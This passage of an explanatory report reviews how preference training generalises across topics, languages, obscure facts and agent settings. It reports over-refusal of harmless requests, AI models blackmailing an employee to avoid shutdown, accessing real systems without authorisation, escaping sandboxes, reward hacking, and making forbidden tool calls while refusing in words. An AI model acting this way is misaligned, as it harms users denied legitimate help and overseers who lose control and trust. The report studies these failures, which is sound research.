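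The first task was to summarise Reddit posts. The training data contained about 120,000 posts with summaries and 64,000 human comparisons, and the unfamiliar test used news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. The other task was following instructions, with models from an earlier project called AlpacaFarm. This task had two unfamiliar test sets. AlpacaEval mixes public instruction and dialogue datasets. Sequential Instructions, which the researchers made with the help of a language model, contains requests with several connected steps. One request is for a simple explanation of the renormalisation group (a tool of theoretical physics), three of its uses and its relationship with scaling laws.

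GPT-4 compared every answer with a reference answer, which gave each method a win rate $W$. The generalisation gap is the drop between the familiar and the unfamiliar test:

$$G = W_{\text{familiar}} - W_{\text{unfamiliar}}$$

A model can do better on both tests and still have a larger gap between them. For example, a model that wins 60% of the time on one test and 40% on the other has a gap of 20 points, while a model that wins 40% and 30% of the time has a gap of 10.

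RLHF beat supervised fine-tuning on all five test sets, familiar and unfamiliar. The drop in performance from familiar to unfamiliar inputs was about the same for both methods on news articles and AlpacaEval, and was much smaller for RLHF only on Sequential Instructions. In head-to-head comparisons, RLHF's win rate against the supervised model rose by about 3.5 points from the familiar instructions to AlpacaEval. Kirk and colleagues concluded that RLHF generalises better as inputs differ more from the training data, but they called the results mixed after accounting for performance on familiar inputs.

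The evidence for a growing advantage therefore comes mostly from one test set. RLHF models also tend to write longer answers, which may help with multi-part requests, whether familiar or not. The choice of judge may matter too. In a check with 25 inputs per test set, GPT-4 preferred the RLHF model's news summaries to the reference 24% of the time and the supervised model's 8% of the time, while human labellers preferred each model's summaries 30% of the time. That sample is too small to overturn the main result.

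The reward model lost little accuracy when the topic changed. It picked the better summary 75.8% of the time for Reddit posts and 71.6% for news, where people also agree less with one another. Best-of-16, which uses the reward model to choose among 16 summaries from the supervised model, dropped as much on news as supervised fine-tuning alone. The researchers therefore attributed the drop to the supervised model, which wrote worse candidates for news.

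They also ran tests within Reddit, using five sizes of another model, OPT. Supervised models trained only on posts from a forum about relationships did almost as well on posts from other forums, and models trained on posts with a negative tone did almost as well on positive ones. For summarising, at least, performance fell more when models trained on short posts were tested on long ones than when the subject or tone changed.

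Kirk and colleagues did not test why RLHF might generalise better. One possible reason is that only reinforcement learning scores the model's own answers, including its typical mistakes.

### Less varied answers

RLHF also made the answers more alike. Kirk and colleagues had each model write 16 summaries of each of 500 posts. The RLHF model's summaries of a given post were much more similar in wording and meaning than the supervised model's, but they contradicted one another about as often. RLHF summaries of different posts were also slightly more alike, which suggests that the model had begun to favour one style whatever the input. That could make its answers worse on rare requests that call for an unusual kind of response. The instruction-following models showed no meaningful loss of variety, though the measures were designed for short texts.

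When Kirk and colleagues tried values of $\beta$ from 0.01 to 1, higher KL penalties gave less varied and generally worse summaries. In theory, a higher penalty should instead restore the variety by keeping the trained model closer to the supervised one.

### Later tests of the same shift

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, repeated the move from Reddit to news with two newer base models, Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B. They compared five kinds of preference training, including GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that rescales scores within a group of answers, as in Nemotron-Cascade. The table shows how often a judge, OpenAI's GPT-5-nano, preferred the model's news summary to the reference.

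| Training | Llama | OLMo |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 16.0% | 39.1% |
| Supervised, on Reddit | 36.1% | 39.0% |
| Supervised, then DPO, both on Reddit | 38.3% | 40.1% |
| Supervised, then GRPO, both on Reddit | 58.8% | 42.8% |
| Supervised, on news summaries by a larger model | 83.4% | 70.5% |

Reinforcement learning with GRPO greatly improved Llama's results on news and shrank the gap between Reddit and news from 23.5 points after supervised fine-tuning to 3.8. With OLMo, GRPO helped only slightly on news, and the gap was larger after GRPO (8.3 points) than after supervised fine-tuning (4.1). DPO added little on news for either model, which fits the weak generalisation of its implicit reward.

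The best results came from making training data for the new topic instead of relying on generalisation. A larger model wrote summaries of news articles, and the smaller model learned from those summaries. This works only for topics a developer can anticipate, and Karouzos and colleagues found that it made the answers much less varied.

Preference training didn't always beat supervised fine-tuning alone. When OLMo was trained on advice questions about engineering and tested on ones about cooking, supervised fine-tuning alone won 64.4% of comparisons, while DPO, GRPO and standard RLHF won between 56.7% and 58.3%.

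Researchers also trained models to avoid unsafe answers about cybercrime and then tested them on requests about violence and physical harm. For OLMo, the results depended heavily on the training method. KTO, which learns from single answers marked good or bad, raised the share of safe answers from 35.9% to 65.7% on cybercrime and from 48.2% to 61.6% on violence, so a little under half of the improvement carried over. GRPO raised the share on cybercrime to 46.3% but slightly lowered it on violence, to 46.6%.

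### New languages

Much of what a model learns in one language carries over to others, even though changing the language replaces nearly every token in a request. The broadest measurements come from training on checkable answers, which is closely related to preference training. In *GRPO Beyond English*, Dobler, Scozzafava and colleagues (2026) used programs to generate logic, arithmetic and similar puzzles in 14 languages. They trained a separate copy of each of nine open models, with up to 8 billion parameters, in each of 11 languages and tested every copy in all 14. The table gives the average improvement, in percentage points, on new puzzles of the types used in training.

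| Test language | Trained in English | Trained in the test language | Share of the gain from English |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 21.8 | 25.6 | 85% |
| Chinese | 20.5 | 27.5 | 75% |
| Bengali | 22.7 | 30.7 | 74% |
| Telugu | 18.9 | 31.2 | 61% |
| Swahili | 17.3 | 32.2 | 54% |

English training also raised scores by 22.1 points in Italian and 23.5 in Korean, two languages left out of training altogether. Transfer was weakest for Telugu and Swahili, which are scarce on the web. For these languages, developers gain most from data in the language itself. Training on a related language can work better than training on English. Spanish training raised French scores by 24.6 points, nearly as much as French training did.

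Generalising to a new language and a new task at once is harder. On 30 kinds of puzzle that the models had not been trained on, training in English added 9.1 points in English, 8.8 in French and 5.9 in Swahili. Dobler and colleagues also found that some combinations of model and training language severely damaged performance in other languages, even while the average improved.

In these experiments, a program checked the answers and was equally accurate in every language. Preference training depends on a reward model, which may be less accurate outside English. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) tested this with votes on Reddit answers. Its method for carrying English preferences over to translated text raised accuracy from 57% to 63% in Korean, 59% to 62% in Chinese and 62% to 68% in Thai. Guessing would give 50%, so even the improved reward models provided a weak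 signal.

Adding translations to the training data doesn't guarantee that a model will perform well in other languages. *Cross-Lingual Optimization for Language Transfer in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that supervised fine-tuning and DPO on 6,400 English examples and their translations did not produce strong transfer. The six target languages included Chinese, German, Swahili and Yoruba.

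Translation also limits what such studies can show. *Language Chain in Alignment* (2026) translates 3,000 *UltraFeedback* comparisons into Chinese, Indonesian, Korean, Swahili and Bengali, and *Implicit Cross-Lingual Rewarding for Efficient Multilingual Preference Alignment* (2025) uses a model trained with DPO in English to align others. Both methods extend preferences recorded in English, so neither dataset contains evidence of whether Swahili speakers, for example, want a different kind of answer.

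Finished commercial models now do well in many languages. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that Fable 5.1 averaged 94.0% on a knowledge test in 42 languages, including Yoruba, Igbo and Chichewa. That average could hide much lower scores in a few languages. For example, 39 languages at 95.5% and three at 74.5% would also average 94.0%. The test measures knowledge more than the quality of open-ended answers, and it can't separate the effects of preference training from those of pretraining on more languages.

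Safety training may carry over less well than knowledge does. Badhe and colleagues cite research by Shen and colleagues that found models were more likely to produce harmful content and worse at following instructions in languages with little training data.

### Obscure facts

When a model doesn't know an obscure fact, preference training can encourage it either to guess or to admit that it doesn't know. Badhe and colleagues describe models that learned from RLHF to hedge or decline when a question was obscure, because a wrong answer would lower their reward. Other models gave generic replies that left out rare details. Their survey also cites evidence that heavy instruction tuning can make a model's confidence a poorer guide to its accuracy on rare facts.

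A simple calculation shows how the judge's knowledge can decide which way the model goes. Suppose an answer that looks right earns 1 point, an answer that the judge recognises as wrong loses 1 point, and "I don't know" earns 0. The model is right with probability $p$, and the judge notices a wrong answer with probability $v$. The expected reward for answering is

$$p + (1-p)\big[(1-v) - v\big] = 1 - 2v(1-p)$$

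If the judge catches every error ($v = 1$), answering has a higher expected reward than admitting ignorance only when the model is more than 50% likely to be right. If the judge catches 80% of errors, this threshold falls to 37.5%. If the judge catches half or fewer, any guess with some chance of being right has a higher expected reward than admitting ignorance. People and reward models are least likely to spot mistakes about obscure subjects, so training is most likely to reward bluffing on those subjects. A judge that penalises unsupported claims or looks things up would change the result.

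Supervised fine-tuning carries a related risk. Kirk and colleagues mention a hypothesis by Goldberg that it trains a model to reproduce the answer in the training example even when that answer conflicts with what the model has learned. On this view, a model trained to copy enough facts it hasn't already learned also learns to make unsupported claims. Reinforcement learning scores the model's own attempts, so it can reward the model for answering "I don't know" when it lacks the answer.

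AA-Omniscience measures this behaviour in current models, using factual questions on 41 topics that the model must handle without searching the web. The net score is the share of correct answers minus the share of wrong ones, and declining scores zero. Anthropic reports a net score of 0.57 for Mythos 5.1. At most 21.5% of its answers were therefore wrong, since the two shares can't add up to more than 100%. Mythos 5.1 declined less often than its predecessor, Mythos 5, and gave more correct and more wrong answers, with about the same net score.

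Knowing facts and recognising one's ignorance are separate skills. *Behold Mythos!*, a report from the education company DeepLearning.AI, says that Claude Fable 5 came first on AA-Omniscience for recalling facts but 15th for declining to answer when it didn't know. Suppose one model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, 15 wrongly and declines 5, while another answers 40 correctly, 24 wrongly and declines 36. The first makes fewer mistakes, but it guesses on three quarters of the questions it can't answer, compared with 40% for the second. Someone who asks mostly about obscure topics will get wrong answers from the first model more often than its overall error rate suggests.

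### Wrong answers to easy questions

In 2024, Lexin Zhou and colleagues described a similar change across families of models in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, published in Nature. They compared older and newer versions of GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM on tasks such as addition, anagrams and geography, and ranked the questions by how hard people find them. The larger and more heavily trained models gave more correct answers overall, and usually did better on questions that people find easy, but they still made errors at every level of difficulty. Early models often avoided a question, while later ones more often gave a plausible wrong answer. People checking the answers frequently missed mistakes on the hard questions.

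The title is open to dispute because accuracy rose, though the later models were less reliable in the sense that users could not tell which answers to trust. Early models may also have avoided questions for reasons other than caution, since a base model may just continue the text instead of answering. Newer models were often both larger and more heavily trained, so the trend can't be attributed to preference training alone. Models have also changed since then, and many now work through a problem at length before they answer.

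The AA-Omniscience results suggest that part of the pattern persists in 2026. Mythos 5.1 declines to answer less often than its predecessor and gives more right and more wrong answers. But the results don't rank questions by human difficulty, so they don't show whether current models have a range of easy questions on which they never fail.

### New wording and unnecessary refusals

Zhou and colleagues also found that newer models answered reworded questions more consistently, although some remained sensitive to wording at every level of difficulty. Later evidence is also mixed. In *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models*, reward models trained on clean text judged noisy text about as well as the paper's best reference models, with accuracies of 63% to 71%. But Badhe and colleagues cite the ReDial benchmark, on which models often failed reasoning problems in African American Vernacular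 English that they reliably solved in standard English.

The best-known failure caused by wording is over-refusal, in which a model refuses a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. Lambert describes an early chat model that was asked how to kill a Linux process, which means stopping a running program. The model declined to help harm "Linux processes or any other living being". Anthropic's Claude 2.1 also refused to help kill Python processes on a server.

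According to *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), stronger safety training also makes models refuse harmless prompts that superficially resemble toxic ones. The training examples may fit two rules equally well, refusing requests for help with violence or refusing requests that contain words such as "kill". Harmless requests that contain these words would distinguish the two rules, but a training set may include few of them.

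The mix of requests in safety training makes this worse. Suppose "kill" appears in 30% of harmful requests and 1% of harmless ones. In a training set with equal numbers of both, about 97% of the requests that contain the word are harmful. If only 1 in 1,000 requests from users is harmful, only about 3% of those containing the word are. A model that learned to treat every request containing "kill" as harmful would therefore be wrong about nearly all such requests from users.

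Over-refusal isn't an unavoidable price of safety, however. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, tested 21 open models, most of them from earlier generations, and found almost no correlation between refusing harmless prompts and complying with harmful ones ($r = -0.03$). These are some of their results on OR-Bench, a set of prompts that look riskier than they are:

| Model | Harmless prompts refused | Unsafe answers to harmful prompts |
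|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |

Qwen did well on both measures and Airavata did badly on both. Refusal patterns were more similar within a family of models than between families, which Al Hasan and Biswas take as a sign that developers' training choices matter more than model size. Lambert also blames developers' data guidelines and system prompts, as well as the training method. Names of groups of people also triggered refusals. Llama-3.1-8B refused 16.3% of harmless prompts that mentioned Jewish people, and Llama-3-8B refused a user who had written only that they were proud of being Jewish.

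Refusal rates in recent commercial models are far lower. In September 2026, Anthropic published these rates for harmless prompts on sensitive subjects, covering 16 policy areas and seven languages:

| Model | Without a system prompt | On Claude.ai |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0% | 0.34% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.01% | 0.59% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.09% | 0.47% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.59% | 1.54% |

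The decline has not been steady. Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card* reports 0.05% for Opus 4 and 0.08% for Opus 4.1. *Claude Opus 4.5: Model Card, Alignment and Safety* reports 0.23% for Opus 4.5 against 0.05% for Sonnet 4.5, with most of the refusals on prompts about chemical weapons, cybersecurity and human trafficking. The test prompts have changed between releases, so small differences mean little. In Anthropic's tests of cybersecurity requests to a coding agent, Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more harmless ones.

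Low rates on these tests show that developers can largely remove a failure once they know about it and have prompts that expose it. They are weaker evidence of how models handle harmless requests that resemble harmful ones in ways nobody has yet noticed. The tests also left out the separate classifiers that screen requests to the public models. Anthropic says that Fable 5.1's cybersecurity classifiers will continue to block some harmless requests because the company chose a wide safety margin. A programmer with an ordinary security question may therefore still get a refusal that is not counted in the table.

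## When chat-trained models act as agents

The refusal rates in the previous section come mostly from chat, where a model can only write text. An agent is a language model connected to tools, such as an email account or a database. It uses them by writing tool calls, which are short structured commands that other software carries out. Preference training has mostly used comparisons of chat answers, so a situation that calls for action can be a rare input even when its subject is common.

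Anthropic ran into this problem with its Claude 4 models. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company looked for the cause and which kinds of training reduced the problem.

### Blackmail in a fictional office

In 2025, Anthropic published tests that put models from across the industry into fictional ethical dilemmas. In one test, the model handles an organisation's email under instructions to serve American interests. The emails reveal that an employee named Kyle is about to shut the model down and is having an affair. Some models, including Claude 4 models, threatened to expose the affair unless Kyle called off the shutdown. They often reasoned that they could not serve American interests if they were shut down.

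In other dilemmas, the model could sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Researchers call such tests honeypots because they present a tempting opportunity to misbehave. The misbehaviour rates below are the shares of runs in which the model took that opportunity.

Kutasov and colleagues considered three explanations for the behaviour. Anthropic's training in good conduct might have rewarded it by accident. Training for other abilities, such as coding, might have caused it as a side effect. Or the conduct training might not have covered situations like these, so that the model fell back on its pretraining prior, the behaviour it would show from text prediction alone. They concluded that this gap was largely responsible.

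The vast majority of Claude 4's conduct training was ordinary chat-based RLHF without tools, but its pretraining text included plenty of science fiction in which an AI turns against people. On this account, the model treated the dilemma as the opening of a dramatic story and continued it as such stories often go.

Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when a scenario gave the AI a randomly chosen name instead of Claude, although it still misbehaved quite often under its own name. This is some evidence that training tied good conduct partly to the character called Claude.

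In a more direct test, the researchers changed the prior by training a base model on 14 million tokens of invented stories about AIs that behave well. They then gave it the same general chat training as a comparison model that had not seen the stories. The model trained on the stories misbehaved significantly less, even though the stories did not target blackmail or the other dilemmas.

The case against the other two explanations is weaker. Conduct improved during reinforcement learning even in a model that had received none of the new data, which Kutasov and colleagues took as a sign that neither kind of training had caused the problem. But that run used only tasks meant to make the model harmless, so it could not have revealed a side effect of training on coding. The success of the stories doesn't rule out these explanations either, since the stories might correct a fault that had some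 other cause.

### Training on similar dilemmas

The researchers first tried training the model on dilemmas like those in the tests. They had Claude generate tens of thousands of dilemmas and kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the model did not take the harmful option. Supervised fine-tuning on these transcripts only reduced Sonnet 4's average misbehaviour rate across three tests from 22% to 15%.

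Selecting transcripts by their scores from Anthropic's RLHF reward model worked even less well. Kutasov and colleagues think the reward model, like Claude, evaluated conduct poorly in these situations. A gap in the preference data can therefore weaken the reward model as well as the model it trains.

They then used a form of context distillation, generating the answers under a temporary system prompt (standing instructions from the developer). The most effective prompt described an AI that thinks carefully about its role, opposes deception, objects openly to unjust rules and leaves final decisions to people. Training on the resulting answers lowered misbehaviour to about 3%.

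The AI avoided the harmful act in every transcript in both datasets, so something else in the answers must have caused the improvement. The AI discussed ethics more often in the transcripts written under the temporary prompt, while in the earlier ones it tended to pass over the harmful option. In one earlier transcript, an AI that assesses damage to fishing boats refuses to sabotage a competing system, but most of its printed reasoning concerns the competitor's safety record. In a transcript written under the temporary prompt, an AI refuses to alter performance data, explains that doing so would falsify records, and plans to object to the unfair measure through proper channels.

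"Reasoning" here means the explanation in the model's visible answer. Kutasov and colleagues turned off the separate reasoning that many models now do before answering.

### Advice to people in dilemmas

In another dataset, the user rather than the AI was in the difficult position. The user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or getting around oversight, and asked Claude what to do. In one example, a cybersecurity architect for a power grid asks how far automatic defences should be able to act without human approval. Claude declines to name a threshold and suggests ways to speed up approval. It says the decision belongs to operations staff, executives and possibly regulators.

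To make these conversations, Claude generated scenarios and prompts from sections of its constitution, Anthropic's description of how Claude should think and behave. It revised the prompts, then drafted answers under a temporary instruction to follow the constitution. Finally, Claude reread each conversation alongside the relevant section and rewrote the answer to fit that section better.

The table shows the average misbehaviour of Sonnet 4 on the three tests after training on each dataset.

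| Training data | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, harmful option avoided | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, answers with more ethical reasoning | About 30 million | About 3% |
| More of the same | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users | 3 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users, prompts not revised | – | 2% |
| Advice to users, answers not rewritten | – | 19% |

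Training on three million tokens of advice worked as well as training on about 85 million tokens of dilemmas like those in the tests. The training conversations contained no autonomous work with tools, so good conduct learned in chat carried over when the model acted as an agent. After this training, the model in the email scenario considered blackmail, rejected it as manipulative, and accepted the shutdown as a legitimate decision by the organisation.

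The subject of the conversations had little effect by itself. Without the final rewriting, misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 19%, even though the model that wrote the draft answers had been told to follow the constitution. This suggests that the quality of an answer matters more than how closely the situation resembles the test. But rewriting may have changed the advice as well as the explanation, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of giving reasons.

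### Documents, stories and unused tools

Kutasov and colleagues also tried to change the model's expectations before any chat training. They trained base models on blog posts, academic papers, podcast transcripts and other documents discussing the constitution, which Claude wrote in the style of pretraining text. Training on a large collection that emphasised stories about well-behaved AIs reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. These figures can't be compared with the 22% in the table, which is an average over three dilemmas for a model that had already completed Anthropic's training.

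The misbehaviour rate was still falling when the collection reached 350 million tokens, over a hundred times the size of the advice dataset. Adding about 12,000 stories in which characters set boundaries, handle self-criticism and stay calm in hard conversations reduced misbehaviour by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. Many of the stories were about ordinary conversations with users. The researchers don't know whether the psychological themes mattered, or whether any stories about kind and ethical AIs would have worked as well.

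Models learned the constitution's contents better from documents than from the same information in question-and-answer form. The trained models still answered somewhat differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what they themselves think. Claude Opus 4.5, a later commercial model, did this too. As in the test with changed names, the model did not fully identify with the character described in training.

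Later reinforcement learning did not undo these gains. When the researchers trained four versions of a small model on tasks aimed at harmlessness, the versions that had started with the constitution documents kept their advantage.

Anthropic's harmlessness training had mostly consisted of harmful requests with little or no system prompt. In a final experiment, the researchers added tool definitions and more varied and complex system prompts to such requests, leaving the user's messages unchanged. The tools were never necessary or useful, and there was always a human user in the conversation. Mixing in these altered requests still made honeypot performance improve slightly but significantly faster during training. The tools and system prompts changed together, so the effect may not be due to the tools alone.

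Unwanted habits can also carry over from agent tasks to chat. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a model trained partly on customer-service and personal-assistant tasks, some of which required it to ask the user for missing information. The model then began asking needless questions in other conversations. Its developers reduced the problem by adding penalties for unnecessary questions and for asking for clarification instead of answering.

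### Why a near-zero score can mislead

Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached a blackmail rate near zero after Anthropic trained it on dilemmas similar to the tests. But in situations very different from that training, it misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5 or the Claude 4.6 models.

Suppose, for example, that there are 100 equally common kinds of dilemma, the model misbehaves 22% of the time in each, and a test covers three of them. Training that removes all misbehaviour from those three kinds and changes nothing else lowers the misbehaviour rate on the test from 22% to 0%, but the overall rate falls only to 21.3%. The test was a fair sample of the model's conduct until the developers trained the model on the same kinds of dilemma that the test covers.

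Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 differ in many ways, so comparing them can't show how much the choice of dilemmas mattered. The experiments on Sonnet 4 give better evidence because every version had the same starting point. Kutasov and colleagues ran these versions through an older form of Anthropic's automated audit, which covers a wider range of misconduct. The version trained on 3 million tokens of advice had the best overall score for misaligned behaviour, better than both versions trained on similar dilemmas.

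*Broadening the training set for alignment*, an essay from January 2026, points out that some inputs are more unfamiliar than others. Suppose a network has learned to recognise forks with three and five tines. A four-tined fork lies between the familiar examples, and a six-tined one lies just beyond them. A wooden fork with two tines, seen from below through a glass table, is much further away. The essay recommends adding both new kinds of decision and new contexts to a model's training. The advice dataset mainly added new kinds of decision, and the unused tools added new contexts.

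### Whether chat answers predict actions

Developers often assess a model's values by describing a situation and asking what it would do. In March 2026, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, argued that the answers are poor evidence of what an agent based on the same model will do. They identified four differences:

- **Inputs.** A questionnaire states the relevant facts in a few lines, whereas an agent has to notice them among emails, chat messages and files.
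- **Outputs.** A questionnaire usually offers a few fixed choices. An agent builds its own course of action out of many small steps, each of which may look harmless.
- **Interaction.** An agent sees the results of its actions and adapts over many steps, while a questionnaire normally ends after one answer.
- **Processing.** The software around an agent gives it memory and prompts it to plan, and both can change what it decides.

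The same argument applies to training, because RLHF and DPO usually compare two text answers to a short prompt, which is closer to a questionnaire than to an agent's work. Training inside one agent system may not solve the problem, because customers can connect the model to software its developer never saw. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young cite an experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which standard RLHF made a misaligned model behave well in chat tests but not in agent tasks. They call the evidence preliminary and leave open how large the difference usually is.

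The advice experiment contradicts the strongest version of this view, because training in chat did change how an agent behaved. But the training worked only with carefully rewritten answers, and Claude 4's original chat training had not been enough.

Direct comparisons of chat and tool use show a gap in many models. Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, gave five open models the same underlying requests with and without tools, in finance, healthcare, education and law. They counted how often a model that had refused a harmful request in chat made an unsafe tool call for the matching one:

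$$\Delta = \frac{\text{requests refused in chat but unsafe with tools}}{\text{requests refused in chat}}$$

This measure leaves out requests that the model would have helped with in chat. The last two columns of the table compare a neutral system prompt with one that contained explicit safety reminders.

| Model | Refused in chat | $\Delta$, all system prompts | $\Delta$, neutral prompt | $\Delta$, safety reminders |
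|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 52% | 63% | 39% |
| Mistral-7B | 44% | 29% | 25% | 23% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 23% | 37% | 11% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 63% | 13% | 25% | 3% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% | 8% | 4% |

Qwen and Llama refused about equally often in chat, but Qwen's refusals were more than twice as likely to fail when the models had tools. A low figure in the table doesn't necessarily mean good judgement. Command R used a tool for only 11% of harmful requests, but every one of those calls was unsafe.

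Unlike the chat versions, the tool versions of the requests named specific tools, so some of the gap may come from more direct instructions. The rules for spotting unsafe calls also flagged between 1.4% and 3.4% of runs with harmless requests.

Gupta and colleagues looked for a cause inside the models and found a pattern of internal activity that separates harmful requests from harmless ones and is related to refusal. In four of the five models, the pattern was weaker when tools were present, and in all five, a weaker pattern made an unsafe call more likely. Restoring the pattern to its level in chat prevented 13% to 90% of the unsafe calls, depending on the model, but mostly by stopping the model from using tools at all. The weaker pattern therefore explains only part of the failure.

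Stronger models have also shown a gap between their words and their actions. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) tested six of them, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2, mostly with requests designed to get around safety training. Every model sometimes refused in its final message after making a forbidden tool call. This happened 219 times even when the system prompt told the model to check that each action was authorised. In some of these cases, the model may have looked up private records without passing them on. Cartagena and Teixeira count the lookup itself as a violation. That is reasonable for medical records, though looking them up is less serious than disclosing them. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) also reports models refusing in words while making prohibited tool calls.

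More recently, *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) trained versions of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b to follow written rules of character. None of the versions gave a harmful answer to a plainly worded harmful request. When the requests were rewritten as mathematics problems, the original model gave harmful answers 8.1% of the time, and the trained versions at most 1.4%. Yet in an agent test similar to Anthropic's, two trained versions sent confidential documents to an outside address, while the original model declined on the same prompt. These individual examples show that better chat results didn't guarantee better actions, but not how often such failures happen.

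### Trying the remedies on other models

*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar combination of documents and chat on open models. Each model was first trained on documents about a specification, a written account of how the model should behave and why, and then fine-tuned on single-turn conversations that followed the specification. In tests where an email agent discovers that it may soon be replaced, misbehaviour fell from 68% to 5% for Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% for Qwen3-32B. Training on only the documents or only the conversations left misbehaviour much higher.

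A smaller experiment suggests why the documents help. Li and colleagues trained two copies of Llama-3.1-8B on the same statements of cheese preferences, such as liking cream cheese more than Brie. One copy had first learned from documents that attributed these preferences to a liking for affordable things, and the other from documents that attributed them to a liking for American things. The first copy then favoured cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the second took more pro-American political positions. The cheese preferences were compatible with either value, and the documents determined which one the model generalised.

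Explaining the values behind its safety rules also made Qwen2.5-32B less likely to reinterpret them to justify harmful actions. After training on the rules alone, it did so in 20% of cases. Adding more detailed rules reduced this to 12%, and adding explanations reduced it to 2%. Both additions also reduced overall misbehaviour.

The experiment extends Anthropic's findings to models from another company, but it isn't an independent replication. Li and Wichers worked in an Anthropic fellowship programme, and Samuel Marks and Jon Kutasov, who both worked on *Teaching Claude Why*, advised them. With enough fine-tuning data, training Qwen3-32B on conversations that included the model's reasoning worked about as well without the documents as with them, so the documents may mainly reduce the amount of fine-tuning data needed.

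OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) reports a negative result with a related method. Korbak and colleagues trained one copy of a model similar to OpenAI's o4-mini on about 340 million tokens of documents about AIs that choose well, a second on documents about AIs that choose badly, and a third on neither. They then trained all three on mathematics, coding and reasoning. On multiple-choice questions resembling the documents, the copies differed in the expected order. In agent tests, their average scores did not differ significantly. In chat tests, both copies trained on the documents behaved as well as the third or better, so the documents' topic may have mattered more than whether their examples were good.

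The two results don't necessarily conflict. OpenAI deliberately left out safety training after the documents, and Li and colleagues found that documents alone achieved much less than documents followed by conversations. OpenAI's documents also described invented AIs in particular scenarios instead of explaining the principles the model itself should follow. It isn't known which of these differences mattered, and nobody has yet shown that Anthropic's method works in another leading company's training.

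### Evidence from later Claude models

Kutasov and colleagues ran their experiments mainly on Sonnet 4 and smaller Haiku-class models. Anthropic has applied the methods to every commercial model since Opus 4.5, which scored zero on the original dilemmas. In July 2026, Anthropic described Claude Opus 5 as its most aligned model so far on its automated audit, and in September it reported a slight regression for Mythos 5.1. These releases also included many other changes, so their scores don't isolate the effect of the new training.

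The audits have also had gaps. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real computer systems. All four happened during security exercises in which the model had been told it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. The audits before release had not revealed misconduct this serious, and they had never included a security exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs of whether it was real or simulated. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told the model to carry out an attack.

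The company then simulated the most serious incident, which involved Claude Mythos 5, and ran each model through the simulation 150 times. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 33% for Mythos 5.1, 31% for Opus 5 and 12% for Sonnet 5. An automated auditor was trying to provoke such actions, so these rates don't estimate how often they happen in normal use. In every harmful run, the model had also correctly reasoned that the situation was fake in some way.

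Mythos 5 offers a rare comparison between two versions of a large, recent model. Anthropic trained one version with a few tasks designed to teach proper limits, such as an impossible assignment that rewarded the model only for accepting failure. It released a version trained without these tasks because the two scored similarly on its tests, employees found the released version more usable, and there were signs that the tasks made the model lazy. Anthropic now thinks leaving the tasks out was a mistake.

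In a later experiment, Anthropic took a checkpoint from midway through Mythos 5's training and continued training it on a broader set of such tasks. It scored the models for biased reasoning, meaning explaining away evidence that should make the model stop, on a scale from 1 (best) to 10. The average was 5.2 at the checkpoint, 4.1 for the released model and 2.8 with the broader training. The released model was also trained with a new penalty for needless questions, so the comparison isn't perfectly controlled, but it supports the view that more varied conduct training helps.

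A lack of such training may not be the whole explanation. Anthropic found no single root cause for the biased reasoning. In a related test, models tried to get out of a restricted computing environment. Anthropic suspects that the differences between models on this test come mainly from reward hacking, in which a model earns rewards through shortcuts its developers did not intend. That would be a harmful side effect of training for other abilities, the kind of cause that Kutasov and colleagues had largely ruled out for Claude 4. If so, developers also have to fix the tasks that reward such shortcuts.

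## How training on one behaviour changes others

Training a model to do one thing can change what it does in situations the training data never included. Reward hacking may have had this kind of effect on Anthropic's recent models. A common explanation is that training shifts broad traits, such as honesty or recklessness, that show up across many tasks.

Suppose a developer rewards a model for admitting uncertainty about medical questions. The model might learn a narrow rule about medicine, or it might become more candid about everything. Both would earn the same reward in training, so only tests on other subjects can distinguish them. If models mostly learn broad traits, both good and bad behaviour on common requests should extend to rare ones that no developer has thought of.

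Marks, Lindsey and Olah at Anthropic proposed one version of this idea, the persona selection model, in February 2026. On their account, a base model has learned to imitate many kinds of people and fictional characters, and later training selects and refines one of them, the assistant. Rewarding one behaviour could then also make the assistant more likely to show other habits of characters who behave that way.

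### From insecure code to bad behaviour elsewhere

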